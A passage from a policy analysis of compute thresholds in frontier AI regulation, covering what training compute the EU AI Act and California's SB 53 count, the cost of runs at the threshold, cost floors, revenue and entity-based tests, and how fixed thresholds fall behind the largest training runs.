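The second reason holds less well now. Since late 2024, developers have put much more work into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. Developers use it to produce "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

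The few figures published in 2025 vary widely. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in September that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000. The company had earlier put the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, so the extra training added about 5 per cent, which is within Heim and Koessler's range. In July, however, xAI announced that it had done reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model "at pretraining scale". If the two stages used roughly equal compute, counting only pre-training would miss about half of the total.

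Neither figure shows what is typical. DeepSeek's covers a relatively cheap model and leaves out earlier experiments, while xAI's phrase comes from a product launch and does not include a number of operations. Developers of leading commercial models seldom publish the split, and it may have changed since. But one prominent exception is enough to make the old assumption unsafe, because the threshold is meant for the largest projects.

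The argument from impracticality still holds for customers who adapt a finished model. It was never as strong for the original developer, which runs its own reinforcement learning on its own or rented chips and knows how much compute it used. Heim and Koessler's argument from scaling laws is harder to dismiss. Compute used for pre-training may affect capabilities quite differently from compute used for reinforcement learning, so two models with the same total of 10^25 FLOP may differ in capability. That is a real defect if the total is used to predict capability, but a smaller one if the rule is mainly meant to give notice that a company has put great effort into a model.

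European lawmakers had already decided against the pre-training rule. A recital to the AI Act counts computation across the activities meant to improve a model before deployment, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by a model). Under the Commission's guidelines, developers should, as a general rule, count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and should always count compute that directly updates its parameters.

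According to the Commission, a developer that has a model write 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten. It need not count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, since such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer that builds a model by combining the parameters of existing ones must also count the compute used to train those models.

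Developers may leave some large items out of the count. They need not include evaluations and red-teaming, because these diagnose a model without improving it. They may also omit exploratory research that only teaches the staff something, failed experiments whose results they discard, separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and, in distillation, the larger "parent" model whose outputs a small model learns from. Computation spent answering users after release does not count either. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds this gap in every threshold he examined.

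This broad count applies when a developer checks whether a model crosses 10^25 FLOP. For models below that level, including when a developer applies the 10^23 test for general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates parameters. The two counts could differ considerably for a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning, because much of the compute goes into generating attempts rather than updating parameters.

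California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, also counts compute broadly. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing the earlier bill. The act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations addresses Heim's worry that a rule about floating-point arithmetic could miss other kinds. The total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes.

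| Type of computation | Heim and Koessler | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53, for the 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Count | Count | Count |
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Leave out | Count | Count |
| Writing private synthetic data | Leave out | Count, including discarded samples | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out | Not mentioned in the definition |
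| Evaluations and red-teaming | Leave out | Leave out | Not mentioned in the definition |

California lawmakers left more for developers to interpret. The most important open question is whether compute used to generate synthetic data counts toward the threshold, because a developer could use a great deal of it before the original training run begins.

### Whether a developer can still know in advance

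Counting compute used after pre-training makes it harder to know at the start whether a rule applies. Suppose a company plans a dense model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of pre-training data. Pre-training will take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10 per cent below the EU threshold. The company then plans reinforcement learning in which the model writes 200 million attempts at problems, averaging 10,000 tokens each, and learns from all of them. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes another six. For 2 trillion tokens, that adds 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

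The Commission's rule covers this model, but Heim and Koessler's rule exempts it. With half as many attempts, the total would be 9.8 × 10^24 and both rules would exempt the model. A company has to fix the size of the model and most of the data before pre-training begins, but it can decide on the number of attempts much later. If the model's scores are still rising when the planned reinforcement learning ends, the company has a good reason to continue.

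The Commission treats the advance estimate as the first of several checks. A developer whose estimate is above the threshold must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks. One whose estimate is below it must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, and must notify the Commission if it learns that the total will pass the threshold. This monitoring lasts for the model's whole life. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, even after release. A company could therefore release a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, keep improving it, and cross the threshold a year later. However, the recital refers to activities "prior to deployment", which gives developers some room to argue that later work should not count.

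SB 53 covers a developer that has begun training a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. A company that plans to use 6 × 10^25 for pre-training and the same again for reinforcement learning should be covered when pre-training starts. If it decides on the reinforcement learning only after seeing the pre-training results, it is covered from that decision. An outsider would find it hard to tell when the company decided.

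This uncertainty matters little for the biggest projects. A company that plans 5 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training knows that it will pass the EU threshold whatever it does afterwards. The uncertainty matters most for a developer whose pre-training falls just short of the threshold, and it affects the early duties most. If such a model crosses the threshold in its second year, its developer may have kept it under ordinary security until then. A cautious developer would act from the beginning as if the rules applied.

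Another company can also take a model over the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues foresaw that a developer might openly release a model trained below the threshold and somebody else might train it further, which the developer cannot include in its estimate. They suggested minimal requirements for the open release of models trained with a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold compute. The Commission instead applies a rough test to the company that modifies the model, treating it as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This spares most customers the repeated measurements that worried Heim and Koessler.

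Counting more stages also makes outside checks harder, because whether an operation counts can depend on its purpose. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP writing synthetic data. The whole amount counts towards the EU threshold if the developer trains the model on the best tenth, but none of it counts if the developer judges the experiment a failure and discards all the data. A cloud provider could not tell the two cases apart, because the chips and the bill would be the same. Pre-training is easier to recognise from outside, since it usually keeps a large group of chips busy on one job for weeks or months. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, their method and the uncertainty in their estimates. A regulator who doubted a figure just under the threshold would have to start with those records.

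## Sparing small developers

Documenting a training run takes staff time, and testing the finished model for dangerous abilities takes much more. A large company can afford this work, but the expense might stop a start-up or university laboratory from building a model at all. The researchers therefore wanted a threshold so high that only rich organisations would reach it.

Developers pay for every hour that a chip runs, so a run with ten times as many operations costs roughly ten times as much. They argue that an organisation that can pay for an enormous run can also pay to comply with the rules. Anderljung and colleagues consider this link between compute and the ability to pay an advantage of a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues add that the largest runs usually need specialised hardware, which would also keep small companies, academic institutions and individual researchers below the threshold.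 According to *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rules aimed at the most expensive models would benefit competition because they would exempt smaller developers automatically. Officials would not have to decide which firms are small or inspect their accounts.

The second step is weaker than the first. Compute indicates what a run would cost at market prices, not how much money the developer has left. A start-up may spend nearly all its investors' money on chips and have nobody to write reports. A university may train a model on a public supercomputer without paying for it.

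### What a run at the threshold costs

Heim and Koessler estimated that performing 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and 10^26 about $70 million. They assumed a developer could rent an H100 for $1.80 an hour, a price they call "rather optimistic". At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a little over five months.

Their result also assumes an optimistic chip speed. To perform 10^26 operations in 39 million chip-hours, each H100 would have to average about 72 per cent of its peak speed. Meta's chips averaged about 35 per cent when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. At that speed, the run would need about 80 million chip-hours and cost about $145 million. DeepSeek reported a cost of about $5.6 million for V3, while Heim and Koessler's rate gives only $2.3 million, which suggests a similar correction. Anderljung and colleagues had calculated from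 public estimates of how many operations a dollar buys that 10^26 operations would cost "nearly or more than $100 million".

| Training compute | Where the number comes from | Cost at Heim and Koessler's rate | Cost if chips average 35 per cent of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Executive order, biological models | $70,000 | $145,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | $7 million | $14.5 million |
| 10^26 | Executive order, SB 53 | $70 million | $145 million |

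Developing a model costs much more than this. Heim and Koessler's figures exclude staff and all computing beyond the pre-training run, such as trial runs, abandoned experiments and reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of producing a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. They give no breakdown, and the newest systems may use far more than 10^26 operations, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from salaries and experiments and how much from bigger runs.

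These omissions strengthen the researchers' argument, because a company that does its own research and reaches 10^26 has spent well over $70 million and can probably afford some testing. The argument is weaker for a company that follows published methods, because it can skip many of the experiments.

The argument is also much stronger for 10^26 than for 10^25, because a start-up can raise $7 million, or even $15 million, in a single funding round. A university laboratory could afford a run of 10^23 operations, the biological threshold, from an ordinary grant, which supports Heim's doubts about setting it so low.

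### The same run gets cheaper

Price-performance, the amount of compute that a given sum of money buys, rises as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that it doubles every 2.1 years for machine learning chips and every 2.5 years for graphics chips in general. On the faster trend, a run that costs $70 million today would cost $35 million about two years later.

The table below shows both main thresholds along that trend, using an invented, constant compliance cost of $2 million per model.

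| Years later | Cost of 10^26 | Compliance as a share | Cost of 10^25 | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 million | 3% | $7 million | 29% |
| 2.1 | $35 million | 6% | $3.5 million | 57% |
| 4.2 | $17.5 million | 11% | $1.75 million | 114% |
| 7 | $7 million | 29% | $0.7 million | 286% |

After seven years, a developer training with 10^26 operations pays what a developer training with 10^25 paid at the start. Actual prices will fall less smoothly, since rental prices depend on demand as well as chip quality. But the decline matters for the researchers' argument, because they defended the cost of evaluations as small compared with the cost of training.

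Pistillo and colleagues note that the cost of training a leading model has risen dramatically, because developers increased their use of compute faster than its price fell. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples every year while its price halves about every two years, the leading developer pays about eight times as much after two years. A fixed threshold that at first applies only to the richest companies comes to cover many others, while the richest train models far above it.

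Cheaper chips let more developers build a model of 10^26 operations, but they do not make that model any more or less dangerous. Heim and Koessler make this point and suspect a misunderstanding behind the EU AI Act's requirement that the Commission consider "increased hardware efficiency" when it revises the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to worry about burdens on small firms and regulators' workload, but it does not weaken the link between compute and capability. If regulators raised the threshold to exempt the newcomers, they would also stop examining models they had thought worth examining, which Heim and Koessler accept would increase the risk to society.

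Total risk could grow as more companies become able to afford to train a given model, even if the risk of each model stays the same. If 500 companies can afford a training run of 10^26 operations instead of five, a regulator has to worry about the least careful of the 500. Regulators can spare small developers and still examine every potentially dangerous model only as long as dangerous models are expensive to train.

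Anderljung and colleagues saw this weakness. Their scheme partly relies on highly capable models continuing to need large resources, which they list as an uncertainty. If "millions of actors rather than a handful" could build frontier models, they write, the best approach to regulation might change significantly. Governments might then focus more on regulating how people use the models and on protecting society against dangerous uses, instead of trying to stop them.

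They did expect the most capable models to go on using vast amounts of compute, even if growth in scale slowed. But exempting small developers depends on a different claim, that dangerous models will stay expensive, which could become false even if the most capable models keep using that much compute. Suppose the first model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon costs $145 million, and a few years later better chips and algorithms cut the cost of building one with that ability to $5 million. Such a model would then cost far less than the leading models, which would still be enormously expensive.

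*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) links the advantages for regulators to a period when developers made progress mainly by scaling up pre-training. Larger runs required scarce chips and energy, so regulators could track the companies buying them, and development became concentrated in a few places. If developers found another way to improve models, governments could no longer count on these conditions.

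### Adding a cost floor

One remedy is to add a minimum training cost to the rule. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, began with a threshold of 10^26 operations and no cost test. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its critics most often complained that the bill would eventually cover far more than frontier models as compute became cheaper. Legislators responded by limiting the bill to models whose training compute also cost more than $100 million.

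A model had to meet both the compute threshold and the cost floor, so the floor could only remove models from the bill's scope. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a training run of 10^26 operations costs $70 million, so the bill would not have covered it. It would have covered only runs above about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and two years later only those above about 2.9 × 10^26. A cost floor therefore works like a compute threshold that rises automatically as chips get cheaper.

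The bill treated fine-tuning in the same way. Someone who adapted a covered model would have become responsible for a new one if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. That much compute costs $21 million at Heim and Koessler's rate, so the $10 million condition would have begun to exempt people after a little more than two years of falling prices.

But adding a cost floor makes a compute threshold less convenient. With chips at 35 per cent of peak speed, the 10^26 run costs $145 million and the bill covers it. A more efficient developer could train the same model for $70 million and not be covered. Prices also differ between customers. A start-up may get a discount from a cloud company that has invested in it, and a company with its own data centres pays no rent for chips, so its accountants must estimate what renting them would have cost.

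Transformer's piece argues that the money spent on a model is an even poorer guide to its performance than compute, but suggests using it as an additional test. A law could cover models that pass a compute threshold, cost more than a certain amount, or have abilities similar to those of models above the threshold. The piece calls this "a bit of a fudge". Joining the tests with "or" widens the rule, whereas the final version of SB 1047 joined its tests with "and" to narrow it.

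### Looking at revenue

A law can also measure a company's size directly. Bommasani and colleagues mention a precedent in the US Fair Labor Standards Act. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue do not meet one of the Act's coverage tests, which exempts them from its record-keeping duties. Like a high compute threshold, this exemption is meant to spare those who would struggle with the paperwork.

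Revenue has some advantages over compute for this purpose. Companies already calculate it for their accounts and taxes, and a fall in the price of chips does not bring new firms under the rule. A developer also knows last year's revenue before it starts to train a model.

Used alone, though, almost any revenue threshold would cover a supermarket chain that trained a small model to forecast demand. Lawmakers therefore have to combine revenue with some condition about the model, as California did in SB 53. A revenue threshold can also miss some AI developers. A start-up can raise hundreds of millions of dollars and spend it on training before it has sold anything, and a laboratory funded by grants or donations may never have much revenue.

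### Regulating the company

In a paper published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in July 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose a more thorough change, which they call entity-based regulation. A law would apply to companies that develop frontier AI, whichever models they build. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ramakrishnan writes on tort law.

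Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on models that learn from broad data and are meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks counts towards the total. The authors present this as an illustration and would consider other sums, or a test based only on compute spending.

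A billion dollars is a high threshold, enough to pay for 14 runs of 10^26 operations at Heim and Koessler's prices, or about seven at Llama's efficiency, excluding salaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms that produce frontier systems. They want legislators to spare start-ups, partly to encourage experiments and partly because few officials understand this technology, and those who do should spend their time on the largest developers.

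They expect such a test to last longer than a compute threshold for two reasons. The group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do, and legislators without technical training can follow spending more easily than training methods. The test would also avoid disputes about which operations count towards a model's total, but it would raise accounting questions, such as whether a cloud company's chip purchases count as research spending if its customers use most of the chips.

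The proposal also addresses serious harm that a developer can cause in ways that have little to do with any one model, such as by letting a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm or failing to notice a saboteur among its employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking, where a failure in a firm's internal processes can make a safe product risky overnight. They contrast it with medicines, which a regulator can approve one at a time because a pill does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Under their scheme, a developer might report regularly on any dangerous new abilities in its systems, so no one would need to decide whether an updated model counts as new.

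Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. Courts and regulators already deal with this trick in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and it would be conspicuous in an industry with so few leading firms. The second objection worries them more. If highly dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the largest companies would not cover those models. They admit they have no very good answer. They suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, and think strict limits on using and possessing powerful models might become necessary, though these would seriously reduce personal liberty.

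### Two awkward developers

The tests give different results for a rich company with a small model and a small company with a large one. A hypothetical technology company has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $3 billion a year on general-purpose AI. Its new model took 5 × 10^24 operations to train, and none of its other models passes 10^26. A hypothetical start-up with 40 employees, $10 million in revenue and $400 million from investors trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which costs $140 million at Heim and Koessler's rate.

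| Test | Rich company, small model | Small company, large model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | Exempt | Covered |
| More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute | Exempt | Covered |
| More than $500 million in revenue | Covered | Exempt |
| More than 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Exempt | Exempt |
| More than $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Exempt |
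| More than 10^26 operations or $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered | Covered |

Exempting the start-up is hard to defend. It has just spent $140 million on computing, so it can afford to test its model, which is the kind the filter is meant to find. A revenue test would exempt it because it has no customers yet. The $100 million cost floor covers it, but on the price trend above, a similar start-up could train an equally large model a year later for less than that and be exempt.

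Exempting a rich company's small model is easier to defend if compute is a good guide to danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it is good enough. They point out that OpenAI's small o3-mini model matched its larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 appeared, and that a developer can run many small models together as one system. A company that spends $3 billion a year can also afford scrutiny, so the wish to protect small developers is no reason to exempt it.

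The approach in the last row handles both cases, and it is easy to administer because few developers would meet either condition. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss several such combinations. One would regulate a whole company once it has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. They think this could be a sensible step towards a test based entirely on the company, although it would keep some drawbacks of compute thresholds. For example, as compute gets cheaper, the rule would cover a growing number of small firms unless the threshold were revised.

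### Whether thresholds protect the largest firms

Critics of frontier regulation worry that it will entrench the companies that already lead. An established developer spreads the cost of its lawyers and testing team over many models. A challenger has to pay for the same staff when its first model crosses the threshold, just as it becomes a serious competitor. Anderljung and colleagues list concentration of power among the possible harms of their own proposals, especially if a government licensed a few companies to develop the most capable systems.

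An article in Transformer argues that compute thresholds protect small developers rather than harm them. It says the alternative, testing every new model, would be "a death knell for many startups" because only the largest companies could afford it. With a threshold that rises slowly over time, only a handful of developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have to comply.

Sparing small developers is a good reason to prefer a threshold over testing every model, but not over having no mandatory tests, because without them small developers would have no compliance costs. The argument also depends on the threshold rising over time. If it stayed at 10^25 operations, within a few years it would cover companies for which the tests cost more than the computing.

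Even with a well-maintained threshold, a developer that crosses it goes from no special duties to all of them. A regulator could make the change more gradual by asking only for notification at first and reserving expensive evaluations for larger runs, but a very small company with a very dangerous model would then get less scrutiny than a big one. Outside the threshold itself, Anderljung and colleagues want regulators to have the power to stop abuses of market dominance, and governments to support wide access to AI systems they judge to be low in risk and high in benefit. They also tentatively expect smaller companies to gain from rules on frontier developers, because a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model could rely on the developer having dealt with the model's risks.

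## Marking the most advanced models of the day

A threshold that rises over time spares small developers and keeps regulators' attention on the largest models. The researchers also wanted governments to watch the models that went beyond anything yet tested, because nobody could predict which new model would be the first with a dangerous ability.

Anderljung and colleagues describe an "unexpected capabilities problem". A language model's overall prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but its skill at a particular task can improve abruptly. Researchers had seen sudden gains in unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi, and modular arithmetic (in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock). A general-purpose model might also have too many abilities for anyone to test them all.

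Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that these leaps are mostly a "mirage" caused by how researchers score answers. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right half the time, it will get the whole answer right about 3 per cent of the time. A larger model that gets each digit right 90 per cent of the time will get the whole answer right 59 per cent of the time. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore makes a moderate improvement look dramatic. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing result is often the one that matters, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. They add that researchers often don't know beforehand which smoother measure would have predicted the leap.

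If someone found such a measure, testers could extrapolate from small models to predict more about the next generation. The paper recommends that developers try this before training by experimenting on small versions of the planned model. Even if abilities grow smoothly, someone still has to know at what point a growing skill becomes dangerous.

Older models are better understood, partly because so many people have used them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that a developer must release a model to a million people before it discovers some of the model's abilities. But people never know everything about an old model. Users found that language models solve problems better when told to reason step by step, and years after GPT-3's release, one user found a string of characters that made it malfunction. Developers also connect old models to new tools, such as search engines.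 A model can therefore become more capable after regulators have stopped watching it.

### Two meanings of "frontier"

Anderljung and colleagues conclude that it is prudent to assume any next-generation foundation model could be dangerous enough to regulate. In practice, this assumption picks out models because they are new, although the paper defines a frontier model by the danger it could pose.

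Some of the authors wanted to remove danger from the definition. If the definition includes it, regulators have to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before deciding whether the rules apply, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. They preferred to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. Regulators might identify such work, for instance, by looking for models that use more training compute than the systems already deployed. The paper leaves the disagreement open and asks readers for comments.

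The choice between the two definitions made little practical difference in 2023. The authors thought no existing foundation model had the severely dangerous abilities they were worried about, so only future models could qualify, and under either definition a regulator would look for runs larger than any before. They suggest 10^26 FLOP in a footnote as a figure that would probably exceed every run to date.

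The two definitions of "frontier" cover different models once somebody builds a dangerous one. Suppose a company trains a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Two years later, ten other developers have built models with the same ability, while the leading companies have moved on to much larger ones. Rules that define "frontier" as dangerous cover all eleven models, while rules that define it as larger than what came before cover only the first of the eleven.

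Anderljung and colleagues write that once regulators have identified systems with sufficiently dangerous capabilities, they will be able to identify other training runs likely to produce the same capabilities, including runs that do not advance the state of the art. They seem to have expected the rules to start with the newest models and later extend to older kinds of model that had proved dangerous.

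Helen Toner, then at CSET, and Timothy Fist, then at the Center for a New American Security, draw the same distinction in CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. The two think tanks had held workshops on frontier regulation in the summer of 2023. Participants included sceptics as well as supporters, and staff from Microsoft and OpenAI gave technical help. Toner also sat on the board of OpenAI's non-profit at the time, so this analysis came from people close to the original group.

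They write that "frontier" can mean the cutting edge, which moves as the field advances, or everything above a certain level of risk. The risk-based meaning departs from ordinary usage because it would eventually include models far behind the state of the art. They also divide the cutting edge into a "thin" frontier of models with unprecedented abilities or scale and a "thicker" one that also includes some systems slightly behind.

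Toner and Fist think governments will probably have to manage the risks of both groups, but they consider the moving frontier the most workable basis for regulation. Although methods for assessing and managing risk were immature and agencies had few people who understood AI, a government could start collecting information. It would be too early for licences or compulsory safety measures. Developers of frontier models would register them and report their training compute, design, test results and security practices, and the staff running the registry would gain expertise. These light duties suit a definition based on novelty, just as Heim and Koessler thought light duties suited a crude metric.

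A threshold meant to mark the most advanced models also leaves out some known dangers. Anderljung and colleagues mention researchers who had a drug-discovery system search for toxic molecules and got more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper leaves such dangerous but narrow systems to more targeted laws, because their developers can foresee the harm much more easily than developers of general-purpose models can.

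Toner and Fist doubt that compute alone can define the frontier for long, since new methods may use it differently. They also expect heavy obligations to encourage evasion. American financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, and many customers avoid this by splitting large payments into smaller ones. Workshop participants suggested adding other criteria, such as benchmark scores, energy use or how far a model has become part of everyday life.

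A law could combine such criteria with compute in two ways. It could set a very high threshold and use the other criteria to bring in extra models, or it could cover many models and let developers earn an exemption, much as American copyright law protects online services from liability if they respond properly to complaints. A very high threshold suits a frontier with few models and is easier on small companies. Covering many models makes the law less likely to miss a dangerous one, but developers of harmless models have to prove that their models are harmless.

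### Above, at or below the frontier

Heim and Koessler describe three groups of models that a threshold could capture and give the range of training compute for each as of mid-2024. The examples in the table come from estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the compute used to train published models.

| Group | Training compute in 2024 | Examples by mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | None known |
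| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Inflection-2 |
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 |

A threshold also covers every model above it, so one set at 10^24 would include all three groups. Heim and Koessler consider models above the frontier the most important to cover, because they may have unprecedented abilities that are hard to predict. A threshold that covered only those models would affect only a few companies, but it would miss any danger in models already in use.

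Including models at the frontier makes sense if a regulator thinks the best current models already show warning signs. Some companies had reported that their models lacked dangerous abilities, and a government might want to check those claims and make sure that every company at that level was running tests. Including models below the frontier is the most cautious choice, but it is also the most likely to burden developers whose models turn out to be harmless and regulators who have to verify the extra reports.

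The best threshold depends on how much compute it takes to train the first dangerous model, which nobody knows. If it takes 5 × 10^25 operations, a threshold of 10^26 misses it, a threshold of 10^25 covers it along with some harmless models, and a threshold of 10^24 covers it along with many more. If it takes 5 × 10^26 operations, all three thresholds cover it, and the two lower ones only add work.

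The American executive order set its general threshold above the frontier, while EU lawmakers set theirs at the frontier. Heim and Koessler read the AI Act as targeting a group of models that changes over time, because it refers to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. They also think there could be a good case for a threshold below the frontier in future, if models improve faster than society learns to cope with them.

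### How a fixed number drifts

A fixed threshold won't keep marking only the most advanced models, because the compute used to train them keeps growing. At about fourfold growth a year, the largest training run is 16 times as big after two years and 64 times as big after three. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was trained with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was trained with about 4.6 × 10^26. That is 22 times as much after 23 months, slightly faster than fourfold a year.

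Both official thresholds therefore fell relative to the frontier without anyone deciding to lower them. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put above 10^26, and it came out a month after President Trump revoked the executive order. The order had required notice of planned and ongoing runs, so it would probably have applied while Grok-3 was in training. The EU threshold was about half the size of GPT-4's run, but by the time Grok-3 appeared, the threshold was a forty-sixth of the largest run, which puts it below the frontier on Heim and Koessler's scale.

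In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name four models above 10^25 FLOP and suspected there were a handful more. Epoch AI later listed 33, released by about mid-2025, and another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out. Some of the 33, such as GPT-4o, were already out when Heim and Koessler wrote. The list includes models from 12 developers, including the Saudi oil company Aramco, so the threshold no longer covered only the leading AI companies.

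Even counting the models is difficult. Epoch AI calculates training compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips and time used, if the developer publishes them. Otherwise it often estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Eight of the 33 models have no compute figure, and Epoch included them because their developers had enough chips and the models performed well.

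Epoch AI also projected how many notable models would exceed 10^26. Its researchers estimated the compute of the largest run in each future year from the money spent on the biggest cluster, the price of chips and the length of the run. They assumed the compute of other models would be distributed below the largest much as it had been since 2010. Then they extrapolated the number of notable models released each year and counted how many would exceed the threshold. They repeated this with pessimistic and optimistic assumptions about investment and about the number of developers able to keep up.

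| Projection by Epoch AI | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^26 by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |

On the median path, the number of models above 10^26 rises from 10 at the start of 2026 to 30 a year later and 80 a year after that, so each year adds more models than the last. The number still reaches 61 in the conservative case, which assumes that AI progress disappoints, that investment levels off once the clusters already under construction are in use, and that only one or two developers keep spending at that level.

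These figures are more likely to be too low than too high for a threshold far below the largest training run. Epoch AI counts only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many users or citations, and treats later versions built on the same training run as one model. It knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP in 2025, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. It therefore warns that the true total could be four or more times its projection when a threshold is two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run. On present trends, 10^26 FLOP will be that far below the largest run before 2030. The projections also ignore any effect of regulation, which might lead some developers to stop just under the threshold.

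Raising the threshold once helps only for a short time. In the median projection, models above 10^27 appear about a year later than those above 10^26, and more than 100 models exceed 10^27 by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* expects the largest models of that year to use 1,000 times as much compute as the largest when the report was written, if current trends continue. If Grok-3 is the starting point, 10^26 would be about 0.02 per cent of the compute used in the largest 2030 run.

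### Following the largest run

One remedy is to define the threshold relative to other models. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold that automatically tracks the highest-compute model, or one that stays an order of magnitude below it. In its database, Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out.

Grok-3's estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP gives a threshold of 4.6 × 10^25 under the one-tenth rule. Epoch AI gives a figure for 25 models over 10^25, and six of them are above this threshold: Grok-3, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.5, Llama 4 Behemoth (which Meta was still training), Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Claude Sonnet 4. The other 19 would be exempt. Some of the eight models without a figure might also be above the threshold.

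The workload would also be much steadier. In Epoch AI's median projection, the number of notable models each year with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute grows by 11 per cent annually and reaches 11 in 2030. That implies about 40 such models from 2025 to the end of 2029, compared with more than 200 above a fixed threshold of 10^26. A regulator with enough staff to examine ten models a year could manage under the relative threshold, but under the fixed one it would face about 20 new models in 2026 and 50 in 2027. The relative threshold could still cover many models if many developers stay close to the leader, as in the aggressive scenario, which has 56 models near the frontier in 2030.

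A regulator would need to know the size of the largest training run to set a threshold at a tenth of it. Leading developers often keep this secret, so the regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and then publish the threshold. But publishing it would reveal the size of the largest run.

Developers would also lose some certainty before training about whether the rules will apply to them. The threshold can only rise, though, because the largest run to date can only get bigger. A company whose planned run is under the threshold when training starts will still be under it at the end, unless it uses more compute than planned. A company that starts just above the threshold may find that a competitor's larger run has raised it enough to exempt its model by the time the model is ready. The company will have paid for some early precautions that the law no longer requires, but it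 will not have broken a rule without knowing.

A more serious weakness is that one company can raise the threshold for everyone. If xAI had used twice as much compute for Grok-3, the threshold would have been 9.2 × 10^25, and four of the six models above would no longer have been covered, though they would have been just as capable. A regulator could reduce this effect by using the average of the five largest runs, or a rule based on rank like Epoch AI's, which a single very large run hardly changes.

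Regulators also have to decide what happens to a model that falls behind. Llama 3.1 405B was above the one-tenth line when Meta released it in July 2024, because the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was Gemini 1.0 Ultra's 5 × 10^25. Seven months later, Grok-3 raised the line and Llama fell below it. It would be odd for Meta's duty to report serious incidents to end because a rival had trained a bigger model. Applying the rule once, at release, avoids this, and the developer could still ask to be exempted from its duties on other grounds.

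Copies of earlier models are the hardest to catch with the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduce or improve on a newly announced result within one to two years. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, outperformed GPT-3 on a wide range of benchmarks and seems to have existed seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. If the compute used to train the largest models grows fourfold a year, a model the size of today's largest will, in about 20 months, fall below one-tenth of the compute of the largest model at that time. A copy usually needs less compute than the original because algorithms have improved. If they improve threefold a year, a copy made after only 11 months will fall below the threshold.

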